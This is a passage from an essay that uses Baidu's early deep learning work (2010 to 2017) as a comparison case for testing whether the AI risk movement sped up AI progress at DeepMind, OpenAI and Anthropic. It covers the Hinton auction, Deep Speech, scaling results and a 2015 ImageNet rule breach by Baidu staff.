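# Chinese AI as a comparison case for the influence of the AI risk movement

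## The acceleration claim and how China could test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) improved very quickly after 2010 in the United States, Britain and China. Three of the leading American and British companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, got part of their early money, staff or sense of purpose from people who feared that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Some of those people, and many of their critics, now think the AI risk movement backfired. Their argument, the acceleration claim, is that the movement helped create these companies, did some of their most important research, and so brought advanced AI forward by months or years.

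China is the closest available comparison for how AI would have developed over the last quarter-century without the movement. The search company Baidu, the online retailer Alibaba, the face-recognition firm SenseTime and the language-model developer DeepSeek built capable AI with few ties to the movement. Their record gives some idea of how far the technology gets on independent drivers, meaning causes of AI progress that would have operated anyway, such as advertising revenue, cheaper chips or state purchasing. It is hard to say how reliable this evidence is, because Chinese engineers read American papers, ran American code and bought American chips throughout the period.

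### The movement and the companies it touched

The AI risk movement consists of the rationalists, effective altruists and allied people and funders who have worked on catastrophic risk from advanced AI since about 2000. Rationalists are a loose community, centred on the website LessWrong, with an interest in reasoning well. Effective altruists try to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. The movement's earliest organisation in the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety* is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in July 2000. Until 2006 its declared mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, which makes any acceleration of AI by the movement less surprising. The Future of Humanity Institute followed at Oxford in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder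 of Skype, paid for much of the early work, and from 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism, gave on a larger scale.

The founding of DeepMind is the oldest of the alleged effects. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, when few serious investors would back the idea. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired one of the co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* gives the same account of an introduction to the first funder. According to *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, Legg had been an early participant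 in LessWrong and had given talks warning about AGI.

The best-known testimony comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the post, took it as a retort, since Yudkowsky had been blaming people like Altman for humanity's coming demise. Altman was in a position to know about OpenAI, though not necessarily about DeepMind. His two specific claims deserve more weight than the superlative, but even if both are true, DeepMind's founders might have found another backer a few months later.

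Altman, Elon Musk and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, partly out of distrust of DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. Hagey also points to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress. If this account is right, any help the movement gave DeepMind also indirectly helped OpenAI. The movement's money came later, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years, with a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. That was eight times what it gave Yudkowsky's institute the same year. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman objected that OpenAI was presenting ordinary capability research as a way to reach safe superintelligence, and would draw money and attention away from people working on the actual problem. The grant itself probably did little to speed up progress, since Microsoft invested $1 billion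 two years later.

### Scaling and human feedback

The research channels matter more, but explaining them requires some background on neural networks. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. Engineers train the network by repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring how wrong its output is, and having the computer adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text. Doing this well requires a fair amount of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, so a good enough predictor is useful for many other tasks.

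In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that suits large-scale training on text. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI used it for the first GPT model in 2018, and hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI then improved the model by scaling, which means increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia processors, when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot.

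Dario Amodei, who ran safety research at OpenAI, led that push. Ngo gives Amodei's reasoning as the journalist Karen Hao recorded it in 2019. Safety researchers wanted a model that people could correct and talk to about human values, but existing models were too weak for such conversations, so the safety agenda required a stronger one. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to lengthen OpenAI's lead over China. Amodei's group then published the scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size, data and computation. Everyone else could use them to estimate how much performance they would get for their spending.

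The same people carried the idea to other companies. Ngo writes that DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2 until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI's safety group and argued for language models. Irving and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model in 2020. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of that year and founded Anthropic. Some critics within the movement call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists in effect. In these critics' view, each time the founders faced a choice, they took the option that sped up AI and then found a safety argument for it.

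The record is somewhat mixed. Radford and Sutskever did not come from the safety community, and Paul Christiano, the most influential safety theorist at OpenAI, seems to have opposed scaling GPT-2. Ngo first cited the scaling laws paper as proof that Amodei would hold nothing back, then withdrew the charge after a commenter showed evidence that OpenAI had delayed publishing the paper for about six months. People in the movement also slowed some things down. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it. The acceleration claim is about the movement's net effect, so any assessment of it has to include these restraints.

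The last alleged channel is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs from a model and pick the better one. Engineers train a second network to predict those choices, then adjust the original model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Christiano wanted to use this method to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others showed that it worked for Atari games and simulated robots, with human judgements on less than one percent of the agent's interactions. OpenAI applied the method to language models, including ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

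How much RLHF contributed to that is disputed. In OpenAI's tests, which Ngo cites, human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model with RLHF to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without it. The smaller model had been trained on the preferences of such raters, so the test probably overstates how good it was, but GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that training on examples of good dialogue would have done nearly as well, and that ChatGPT drew so much attention because it was free, easy to use and came after two years in which the public had not noticed how good the models were. A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently built without RLHF, began behaving erratically, which counts somewhat against Christiano's argument.

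In the discussion under the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, a figure Christiano was willing to accept. Habryka put total spending at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase two to five percent. Christiano took that to mean a week or two of faster progress, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had sped up progress by one to four weeks in total. Habryka thought the new money was targeted at AGI three to five times more directly than the average dollar, and saw some chance that competition between companies would make the effect much larger.

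Other estimates are far bigger. One commenter under *What just happened?*, who doubted much of Ngo's case, still accepted an upper bound of 24 to 48 months of acceleration from the safety community as a whole. Harsher critics think OpenAI's existence alone brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Part of the difference between a month and several years arises because some estimates cover one product launch and others a whole movement. Most of the rest comes from different beliefs about what everyone else would have done.

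### What the researchers say in their defence

Several of the defences do not dispute the acceleration. The most elaborate is the overhang argument, which starts from the premise that chips get cheaper whether or not anyone builds large models. If developers hold back, unused computing power accumulates, and whoever moves first can jump from small systems to enormous ones in a short time. An early start uses up this spare capacity, so progress is slower later, when the systems are dangerous and each extra month of study is worth most. Christiano preferred a world in which the decisive training runs cost $10 billion to one in which they cost $1 billion, because the cheaper runs leave room for a sudden jump. Ngo answers that the AI boom led to new chip factories and data centres, so the early start increased the stock of hardware it was meant to use up. A commenter replies that the argument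 was always about the speed of progress at a given level of capability, not the calendar date. That may rescue the argument, but it still means conceding that AI capabilities arrived earlier.

Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, also concedes this in a long reply to Ngo, accepting that work on making models behave well will nearly always make them sell better, because bad behaviour is one of the product's most visible faults. But Marks argues that the benefits may be larger than Ngo allows, since present systems mostly refrain from harm they could do and reason in text that people can read and monitor. Others argue that somebody was going to lead the field, and that it was better for the leaders to be people who worry about the risks. These are all arguments that the acceleration was worth it.

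The oldest defence, that somebody else would have done it anyway at about the same time, does contradict the acceleration claim. Hao rejects this defence outright, arguing in *Empire of AI* that the race to scale could only have started in Silicon Valley, not in China. Ngo, who is otherwise hard on OpenAI, thinks Hao is wrong because she does not take the falling price of computation seriously enough. On that view, a training run that needed a billionaire who believed in it in 2020 would have fitted an ordinary research budget some years later. Hao and Ngo disagree about what people outside the movement do when left to themselves, which the Chinese case might show.

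### How a comparison case works

A comparison case is a group that a suspected cause barely reached. Researchers use it to estimate what would have happened without that cause. For example, to test a flu vaccine, a county could vaccinate everyone in one village and nobody in the next, then compare the number of cases in spring. If the villages are otherwise alike and their residents don't mix, the difference is the effect of the vaccine.

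But suppose the children of both villages go to the same school. Vaccinated children catch flu less often, so they pass less of it to their classmates, and the unvaccinated village has a mild winter as well. The county finds almost no difference and concludes that the vaccine does almost nothing, even though it protected people in both villages. This effect on the comparison case is called spillover. The comparison can also mislead if the villages differ in other ways. If the unvaccinated village has many more elderly residents, it will have more cases even if the vaccine does nothing, and the county will credit the vaccine with a difference caused by age.

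P(x, y) is the level Chinese AI reaches by a given date when x is the amount of AI risk advocacy inside China and y is the amount in the United States and Britain. Zero means none, and one means about as much as the United States and Britain actually had. China's actual level is roughly P(0,1), because there was little advocacy at home in the years when the industry took shape and a great deal abroad. Answering the question also requires knowing P(0,0), the level China would have reached with no such movement anywhere.

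Now let A(1) be the level American AI in fact reached, and A(0) the level it would have reached without the movement. The acceleration claim is that A(1) is well above A(0). The visible quantity is the gap between the two countries, A(1) − P(0,1), and it splits into three parts:

A(1) − P(0,1) = [A(1) − A(0)] + [A(0) − P(0,0)] − [P(0,1) − P(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the movement on American AI. The second is the difference between the two ecosystems in talent, capital, chips, data, and how freely firms can spend on speculative projects. The third, which is subtracted, is spillover. So the gap measures the effect of the movement only if there is no spillover, which lets P(0,1) stand in for P(0,0), and the ecosystems are otherwise similar, which lets P(0,0) stand in for A(0).

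Invented numbers show how badly this can go wrong. If we measure progress in years since 2010, American AI in 2025 is at 15 by definition, and we can put Chinese AI at 14. The movement may have changed nothing, in which case the gap of 1 comes entirely from China's slightly weaker ecosystem. Or the movement may have sped up American AI by 4 years, so that A(0) is 11. China on its own would have reached only 8, and imported progress added the other 6 years. The gap is then 4 + 3 − 6, which is also 1. The same gap is therefore consistent with the movement having no influence or a very large one.

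The two errors work in opposite directions and would cancel only by luck. Spillover narrows the gap and hides an effect of the movement, while a weaker ecosystem widens the gap and can be mistaken for such an effect. Spillover could even be negative, if American alarm about AI led Washington to keep chips from Chinese firms. A small gap between the best Chinese and the best American system is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the useful evidence is how particular Chinese advances came about.

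### Where a Chinese advance can come from

Diffusion is the spread of ideas, people, code, trained models, chips and proof of feasibility from one group to another. Diffusion from the United States counts as spillover only if it came from the movement, so the test has to remove only that part. P(0,0) still includes the rest, because in a world without the movement Google would still have published papers, Nvidia would still have sold processors, and Chinese engineers would have used both.

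So an advance can have any of three origins. It can have domestic causes, as when a Chinese company pays for research because better ad targeting earns more money. It can diffuse from sources that advocacy did not affect. The transformer is the clearest example, since Google researchers with no special interest in AI risk designed it. Or it can diffuse from a risk-linked source, an organisation whose founding, funding or key staff owed something to concern about AI risk, chiefly DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only diffusion from risk-linked sources contaminates the test. Most advances mix the three, and what matters is whether they could have happened without the risk-linked part.

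Sorting advances in this way can mislead, because a "risk-linked" advance was not necessarily caused by the movement. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* points out that Radford's first GPT had no connection with safety work and was a natural thing to do with a transformer. Radford might have done it at Google a year later. Treating everything from OpenAI as contamination therefore discards some good evidence, but this is the safer error, since the opposite one would credit China with independence it did not have.

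The other problem is that the movement can come to influence a source that it didn't affect at first. It had not influenced Google's work when Google published the transformer. After ChatGPT, Google's managers declared an emergency, merged their own AI group with DeepMind and put far more into large language models. A Chinese team that borrowed from Google in 2018 was therefore using an unaffected source, but by 2024 Google was in a race that OpenAI had set off. The test is most reliable for the early 2010s and becomes steadily less so after that.

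The knowledge that very large language models work is the hardest import to trace, because it leaves no record like a paper's citations or an engineer's career history. It may also be more valuable than papers or engineers, because it turns a gamble into an engineering project. Even a company that writes all its own code can depend on someone else having shown that such a model works.

### How to read the evidence

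Testing the claim means establishing, for each period, what Chinese organisations did, when they did it, and whether a risk-linked source had already demonstrated the approach. The answers bear on two rival hypotheses. The independence hypothesis is that Chinese AI would have progressed about as far and as fast without any risk-linked source, while the dependence hypothesis is that it would have fallen well behind its actual progress.

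A Chinese advance that needed no risk-linked precedent is evidence for independence, since dependence makes such advances less likely. The strength of that evidence depends on the advance. A better face-recognition system shows that companies can have ordinary commercial reasons to fund deep learning, but not that those reasons would have led them to fund GPT-3. The evidence also applies to the United States only to the extent that American firms had similar motives, though they presumably had at least as much scope to act on them, given their greater capital and easier access to chips.

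A Chinese advance that followed a risk-linked precedent is weak evidence for or against the acceleration claim. A sensible company copies a method that works, whether it would have found the method alone in six months, in six years or never, so we should expect copying even if the claim is false. This holds even when the copy is excellent or cheaper than the original, because quality and cost are evidence of the company's skill, which is not in dispute.

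A long delay that ended only after a risk-linked precedent appeared is weak evidence against independence. If Chinese companies had the people, money and published ingredients for years but moved only once OpenAI had shown the result, the ingredients were apparently not enough. The evidence is weak because waiting has other explanations. The chips may have been too expensive, or managers may have had better uses for the money that year. A follower also has good reason to let a rival pay for the experiment, so without OpenAI the same company might have moved sooner. Even if none of these explanations applied, a two-year delay would show only that nobody in China moved within two years. On Ngo's view of falling computing costs, somebody would have moved eventually, and the acceleration claim depends on how long that would have taken.

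## Baidu adopts deep learning, 2010 to 2013

Baidu adopted deep learning almost as soon as the method worked, and its engineers were using it by July 2012. That autumn, its managers tried to hire Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto professor who had done the most to revive neural networks. They did so within weeks of the result that made his group famous. At the time, DeepMind was two years old and had no product, and OpenAI did not yet exist.

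### Speech recognition

Deep learning had its first commercial success in speech recognition. Most speech systems then used one statistical model to follow the order of sounds and another, a Gaussian mixture model, to judge which sound each slice of audio probably was. A neural network can make that judgment instead. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) recount in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that researchers had tried this two decades earlier, using networks with a single layer between input and output. They had neither the hardware nor the training methods for deeper networks, and the single-layer networks improved results too little to replace the mixture model.

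In 2006 Hinton and colleagues published a way to train deeper networks. They trained one layer at a time, each new layer learning to model the activity of the layer below, and only then adjusted the whole stack on labelled examples. Hinton took the method to Microsoft Research in 2009 and worked on speech there with Li Deng and Dong Yu. In a tutorial, *Deep Learning from Speech Analysis/Recognition to Language/Multimodal Processing*, Deng (2014) gives error rates for the old and new systems:

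| Task | Training audio | Mixture model | Deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT (short read sentences) | 3 hours | 24.8% | 23.0% | 7% |
| Voice search | 24–48 hours | 36.2% | 30.1% | 17% |
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 hours | 23.6% | 15.8% | 33% |
| Switchboard | 2,000 hours | 21.7% | 14.6% | 33% |

The deep network's advantage was much larger on the tasks with hundreds of hours of audio, although the comparison between rows is rough because the tasks use different error measures. A search company with a voice service collects that kind of data as part of its normal business. According to Deng, who had a stake in the new method, the research community had made no progress on conversational speech for more than ten years before this.

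Chinese engineers could learn about deep learning within China. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory helped scale up the method, and in October 2012 Rick Rashid, the head of Microsoft Research, demonstrated a system in Tianjin that translated spoken English into Mandarin in real time.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

A result in image recognition convinced everyone else. ImageNet is a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began building in 2007. From 2010 her group ran a yearly contest on a smaller set with 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each picture and scored an error if none was right.

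*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the contest's error rates. The winner had 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and nobody entered a deep network in either year. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered one and got 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using older methods, had 26.2%.

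The network, now known as AlexNet, was mostly an old design. It was a convolutional network, which passes the same small filters over every part of an image, so what it learns about an edge or an eye in one corner applies everywhere. Yann LeCun had built such networks in the 1990s to read handwriting. A LeCun network from 1998 had 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had 60 million, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Networks that large tend to memorise their training examples. The Toronto group reduced this with dropout, which switches off a random half of the feature detectors on each training example, so that none can rely on a particular set of others. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) had described the method that July in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*.

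Graphics chips made the thousandfold increase possible. An ordinary processor does its calculations more or less one after another, while a graphics chip has hundreds of small units that work at the same time, because a video game has to draw many parts of the screen at once. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers, and this work is easy to split among the units. In 2006, Nvidia had released CUDA, software for running other kinds of programs on its graphics chips. Krizhevsky and Sutskever used two Nvidia gaming cards with 512 units each, which trained their network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have.

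A year later, in 2013, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. A joint team from Microsoft Research and the Harbin Institute of Technology reached an error rate of 16.1%, slightly better than AlexNet's result without extra data.

### Who paid for the research

The known backers of this work were a university, technology companies and the American military. Hinton had a chair at a public university. Google gave his group $600,000, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). Microsoft hired Hinton as a consultant on speech, and Deng notes that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had run a deep learning programme since 2009. Stanford, the University of North Carolina, Google and Facebook sponsored the ImageNet contest. Nvidia gave the Toronto group nothing at first, and refused Hinton's request for a free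 graphics card even though he had just told a thousand researchers to buy them.

None of these was an AI risk funder. A small undisclosed gift is possible but unlikely to have mattered, because in 2012 the movement had little money and Open Philanthropy's large grants were still years away. The main ideas were also older than the movement. Hinton co-wrote the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each weight in a deep network, and LeCun's convolutional networks were reading bank cheques by the mid-1990s. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, but in 2012 he was one of Hinton's students.

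### Kai Yu and Baidu's first offer

Kai Yu, who brought deep learning to Baidu, took a doctorate in Munich and then worked at Siemens and NEC. According to *Kai Yu's Home Page*, he ran a department at NEC's laboratory in northern California until April 2012. He was on the NEC team that won the ImageNet contest in 2010 with a 28.2% error rate. That system relied on hand-designed measurements of edges and texture, so Yu understood the approach that AlexNet later made obsolete. In 2009 he had also co-chaired one of the early workshops on learning such features automatically.

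Yu moved to Baidu to run its multimedia department. *AI教父Hinton差点成为中国打工人* (Decode, 2021), an article from the Chinese technology site PingWest, reports that Baidu began buying graphics chips on a large scale that year and built a system for training networks on them. Yang and Yu date the company's successful work on deep learning from July 2012 in their abstract for *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*. That is about three months before Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in Florence, so Baidu did not need the ImageNet result to get started, and the speech results are the more likely reason it did.

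Baidu's management was looking for technical help in 2012. In September its founder and chief executive, Robin Li, lectured at Tsinghua University on nine hard problems he wanted the students to solve. Baidu's chief scientist left the same month, and the company wanted a successor more interested in long-term research. In October Yu briefed Li on deep learning and recommended Hinton, whom he had met at a workshop in Canada. Li had the vice-president for strategic investment contact Hinton, and Baidu offered $12 million to employ Hinton and his two students for three years.

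Hinton and Baidu had nearly agreed when his students, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, objected that a company would probably pay much more to acquire a business than to hire three employees. Hinton asked Baidu whether he could look at other offers, and Baidu said yes. The three set up a company, DNNresearch, with no products and no plans for any. A Toronto lawyer told Hinton he could either hire a professional negotiator, who might annoy the buyers, or hold an auction.

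### The auction

The auction took place in December 2012 at Lake Tahoe, during the NIPS machine learning conference. The journalist Cade Metz reconstructs it in *Genius Makers* (2021). Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind emailed their bids to Hinton in his hotel room, and he kept each bidder's identity from the others. After each bid, the companies had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million, and the auction ended if none did.

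DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft withdrew at around $20 million, came back, and withdrew for good at about $22 million. Yu had been bidding for Baidu, but at $24 million an executive in Beijing took over. Hinton cut the bidding interval to half an hour as the price passed $30 million and then $40 million. Near midnight, with the price at $44 million, he paused the bidding to sleep. During the night he decided to sell to Google, and the next day he emailed the bidders that the auction was over.

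By the end, only two companies were left and the price was rising a million dollars at a time, so Baidu must have offered at least $43 million for three people and their research. That was more than three and a half times its original offer. A heading in Decode's article calls Baidu the highest bidder, but nothing in the article supports that.

DeepMind was the only bidder with any connection to the AI risk movement, and it had little effect on the outcome. Baidu had made its first offer before there was an auction, and the other three bidders more than doubled the price after DeepMind left. Baidu did not lose for lack of money. Hinton later admitted that he had wanted Google to win all along. Yu had guessed this because a slipped disc kept Hinton from flying to China. The injury was part of the reason the best-known research group in the field went to an American company.

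### The Institute of Deep Learning and its products

Yu was fairly content with losing. He thought the bidding had taught Baidu's leaders how much deep learning would matter, and their next moves suggest he was right. Early in 2013 Li announced an Institute of Deep Learning and made himself its director. According to Huanqiu's *李彦宏:百度牵头组建深度学习国家队 向女排学习*, he later said he took the title because his name would attract experts, not because he knew much about the subject. Business Insider India's *Google's Big Chinese Competitor, Baidu, Is Setting Up Shop In Google's Backyard* (2013) reported that in April the institute was opening an office in Cupertino, about six miles from Google's headquarters.

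The location made sense because there were so few people to hire. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, estimates that the world had about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still students. Baidu hired Andrew Ng, its most prominent recruit, in 2014.

Yang and Yu report that by the next NIPS conference, in December 2013, Baidu was using deep learning in mobile voice search, image search, online advertising, web search, optical character recognition (reading the text in a picture), a photo app and a translation app. Baidu also let outside developers use its speech and face recognition for free.

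The value of each of these is hard to estimate because Baidu does not seem to have published figures for any of them. Advertising is the easiest to reason about because Baidu made nearly all its money from it. A search engine typically charges an advertiser only when somebody clicks, so it has to predict how often users will click each advert. Suppose one advertiser pays 3 yuan a click and 2% of users click, while another pays 2 yuan and 4% click. The first advert earns 6 yuan per hundred showings and the second earns 8. A system that misjudges the click rates and picks the first earns 2 yuan less per hundred searches. Baidu handled an enormous number of searches, so even a slightly better predictor could pay for a lot of graphics chips.

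The other products probably made money less directly. Voice search helps people who find typing on a phone awkward, and people who search more see more adverts. Reading the text in photographs makes a translation app more useful and gives a search engine more to index. Search companies also had a defensive reason to invest. An industry analyst in *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) thought they had run out of ways to improve on typed keyword search. None of these commercial motives depends on believing in AGI or fearing it.

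### An import from an unaffected source

This period provides the clearest evidence in the comparison, and it favours the independence hypothesis. Baidu imported deep learning from Toronto and Microsoft, which would very likely have developed it without the AI risk movement. A Chinese company with a profitable search engine would then have had the same research to copy and the same reasons to copy it.

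The episode is evidence of fast adoption, not of independent invention. Chinese institutions had little presence in the ImageNet contest before 2012. The Harbin Institute of Technology entered in 2010 and had an error rate of 78.7%, and no team from mainland China appears in the 2011 or 2012 results. Yu did his winning work in California. There is little reason to think a Chinese laboratory would have produced its own AlexNet within a few years.

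That matters less for the AI risk movement than it might seem, because Hinton would have done his work without the movement. It matters more for the later part of the acceleration claim, which is about who was willing to pay for an expensive experiment before anyone knew it would work. Baidu bid more than $40 million for Hinton's group, but only after the group had shown that its method worked. The group had done so with a network that ran on two gaming cards, while OpenAI used 10,000 processors for GPT-3.

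## Baidu's Silicon Valley lab and early scaling research, 2014 to 2017

After failing to recruit Hinton's group, Baidu built a laboratory where deep learning researchers already lived. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng as chief scientist and put him in charge of a new lab in Sunnyvale, California, a few minutes from Google's headquarters. Ng had taught at Stanford and helped start Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. By the end of 2017 the lab had built one of the best speech recognisers in the world. It had also measured how predictably neural networks improve with more data, two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws.

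### Ng's lab

Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on the lab and a development office on the same floor, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). Ng hoped to hire 70 researchers and engineers by the end of 2015. Big Technology's profile of Dario Amodei (2025) puts Ng's budget at $100 million, which may cover a shorter period or only the research.

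Baidu's earlier Silicon Valley office had about 30 senior engineers and researchers, all of them Chinese, and the company wanted to recruit more widely. Adam Coates, who had worked with Ng at Stanford since his student days, ran the new lab. In 2013 his Stanford team had roughly matched Google Brain's best-known network using $20,000 worth of Nvidia chips, about a fiftieth of what Google's version cost. Bryan Catanzaro, another early recruit, came from Nvidia.

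Ng wanted projects that could significantly change the lives of at least 100 million people, and Coates still described the lab's purpose that way to Y Combinator (2017) three years later. Their main scientific goal was software that learns without people labelling its examples. AI risk was not a motive, and Ng told Fortune (2015) that the hype about superintelligence was overblown. Baidu's motives were commercial. Robin Li had told investors in April 2014 that deep learning had helped raise that quarter's revenue and profit. The company also faced a new rival, and Baidu's share of desktop searches in China had fallen from 80% to 75% in a year.

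### Deep Speech

In 2014, deep networks in speech recognisers still usually only identified the sound in each slice of audio. Specialists built and tuned the other stages, such as the pronunciation dictionary. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) replaced nearly all the stages with a single network that converts audio into letters.

Software first turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch in each fraction of a second. For each time slice of the chart, the network gives a probability to each letter of the alphabet, a space, an apostrophe and a blank. One of its five layers is recurrent, meaning it passes information from one slice to the next. It does this in both directions, so the guess about one sound can depend on what comes before and after it.

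Training such a network is difficult because a transcript gives the words but not when each letter occurs. The lab used connectionist temporal classification, a method that Alex Graves and others had published in 2006. The software merges repeated letters and then drops blanks, so a run of guesses such as c, c, blank, a, t, t counts as "cat", as do many other runs. The method adds up the probabilities of all these runs and adjusts the network's weights to raise the total, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

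The trained network spelled words phonetically, such as "bostin" for "Boston". The lab corrected these errors with a separate language model, a table of how often short word sequences occur, compiled from 220 million phrases of web text. The software chose the transcript with the best combined score from the network and the table.

The lab collected 5,000 hours of people reading aloud and added more than 2,000 hours of existing recordings. It mixed in background noise from public videos. It also played loud noise through some readers' headphones, because people speak differently in noisy places. To process this much audio, the engineers divided the work among several graphics chips and split single recordings in half.

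Deep Speech got 16.0% of words wrong on the full version of a standard test of telephone conversations, compared with 18.4% for the best published result. Many researchers reported results only for the easier half of the test, so some published error rates were lower. On 82 noisy recordings, Deep Speech had an error rate of 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for Google's system, the best of four commercial rivals. The lab created this small test itself, but it left out recordings the rivals could not transcribe at all, which worked in their favor.

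Deep Speech's design outperformed conventional systems only when trained on a lot of data. With 300 hours of training audio, it had an error rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.5% for a conventional system. With 2,300 hours, its error rate fell to 16.0%, while a conventional system trained on 2,000 hours had 19.9%. The lab therefore had a practical reason to test the effect of even more data.

### Deep Speech 2

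*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) scaled up the network, the training data and the computing power. (Amodei's name comes first because the list is alphabetical.) The best English network had 11 layers and 100 million parameters. The team trained it on 11,940 hours of English speech, and trained a Mandarin version on 9,400 hours. A single training run would have taken three to six weeks on one graphics chip. The engineers cut this to three to five days by splitting the examples among 8 or 16 chips and combining the corrections from each. Switching to Mandarin mostly meant replacing the alphabet with about 6,000 Chinese characters.

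The lab compared its systems with people, mostly Americans whom it paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to transcribe the English recordings. The table gives the percentage of words wrong in English and of characters wrong in Mandarin:

| Test | Deep Speech | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud | 4.94 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Audiobooks, clear | 7.89 | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 21.74 | 13.25 | 12.69 |
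| Indian-accented English | 45.35 | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| English in real background noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| 100 Mandarin voice queries, against five people working together | – | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 250 Mandarin voice queries, against one person | – | 5.7 | 9.7 |

The system made fewer errors than people on clear read speech and short Mandarin queries, but far more in noise. The Mandarin samples were small, and the system's 3.7% error rate on a hundred utterances was effectively tied with the human rate of 4.0%. Still, short queries were what Baidu's customers spoke into their phones. A slightly simplified version could run on Baidu's servers with hardly any delay, and its error rate was 6.1%, compared with 5.8% for the research system.

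The team also trained the same model design on different amounts of recorded English. The error rate was 29.2% with 120 hours, 13.8% with 1,200 and 8.5% with 12,000. Amodei and colleagues described this as a power law, a relationship in which multiplying the data by a fixed number always cuts the error by the same percentage. They put the cut at about 40% for each tenfold increase. The fit was loose, since the first tenfold increase cut errors by 53% and the second by 39%. Still, the lab could now estimate how much another 10,000 hours of recordings would reduce errors.

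### The ImageNet breach

Another Baidu team was scaling up image recognition. Ren Wu of the Institute of Deep Learning had built a large supercomputer for this work, and in 2015 his group announced an error rate of 4.58% on the ImageNet test. The Register (2015) reported error rates of 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft. A Baidu scientist boasted that the company was "leading the race in computer intelligence", according to Slashdot's *Baidu Forced To Withdraw Last Month's ImageNet Test Results* (2015).

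The contest's rules allowed two submissions a week to the server that held the test answers, or about 48 between November and May. In June the organisers of ImageNet (2015) reported that Baidu's team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in that period, including more than 40 in five days. Versions of a program can score slightly differently by luck, and a team that tests many of them can keep the one that scores highest. Baidu's lead over Google was 22 pictures in 10,000, which is small enough that this could explain it.

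The organisers told Baidu to stay out for 12 months. AIwire (2015) reported that the company dismissed Wu, a team leader, after finding that he had directed junior engineers to break the submission limit. Wu had believed that a team of five could make more submissions, and a machine learning researcher thought there was reasonable doubt about his intent (*AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport*, 2015).

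Whatever Wu intended, Baidu had bought a supercomputer to run an existing method at a larger scale, and his team then bent the rules to gain a fraction of a percentage point. Rivalry with Google was apparently enough to motivate both. The two companies were competing for a public score on a well-defined task, so the rivalry gave nobody a reason to spend the same money on work that had no leaderboard.

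### Learning curves in four fields

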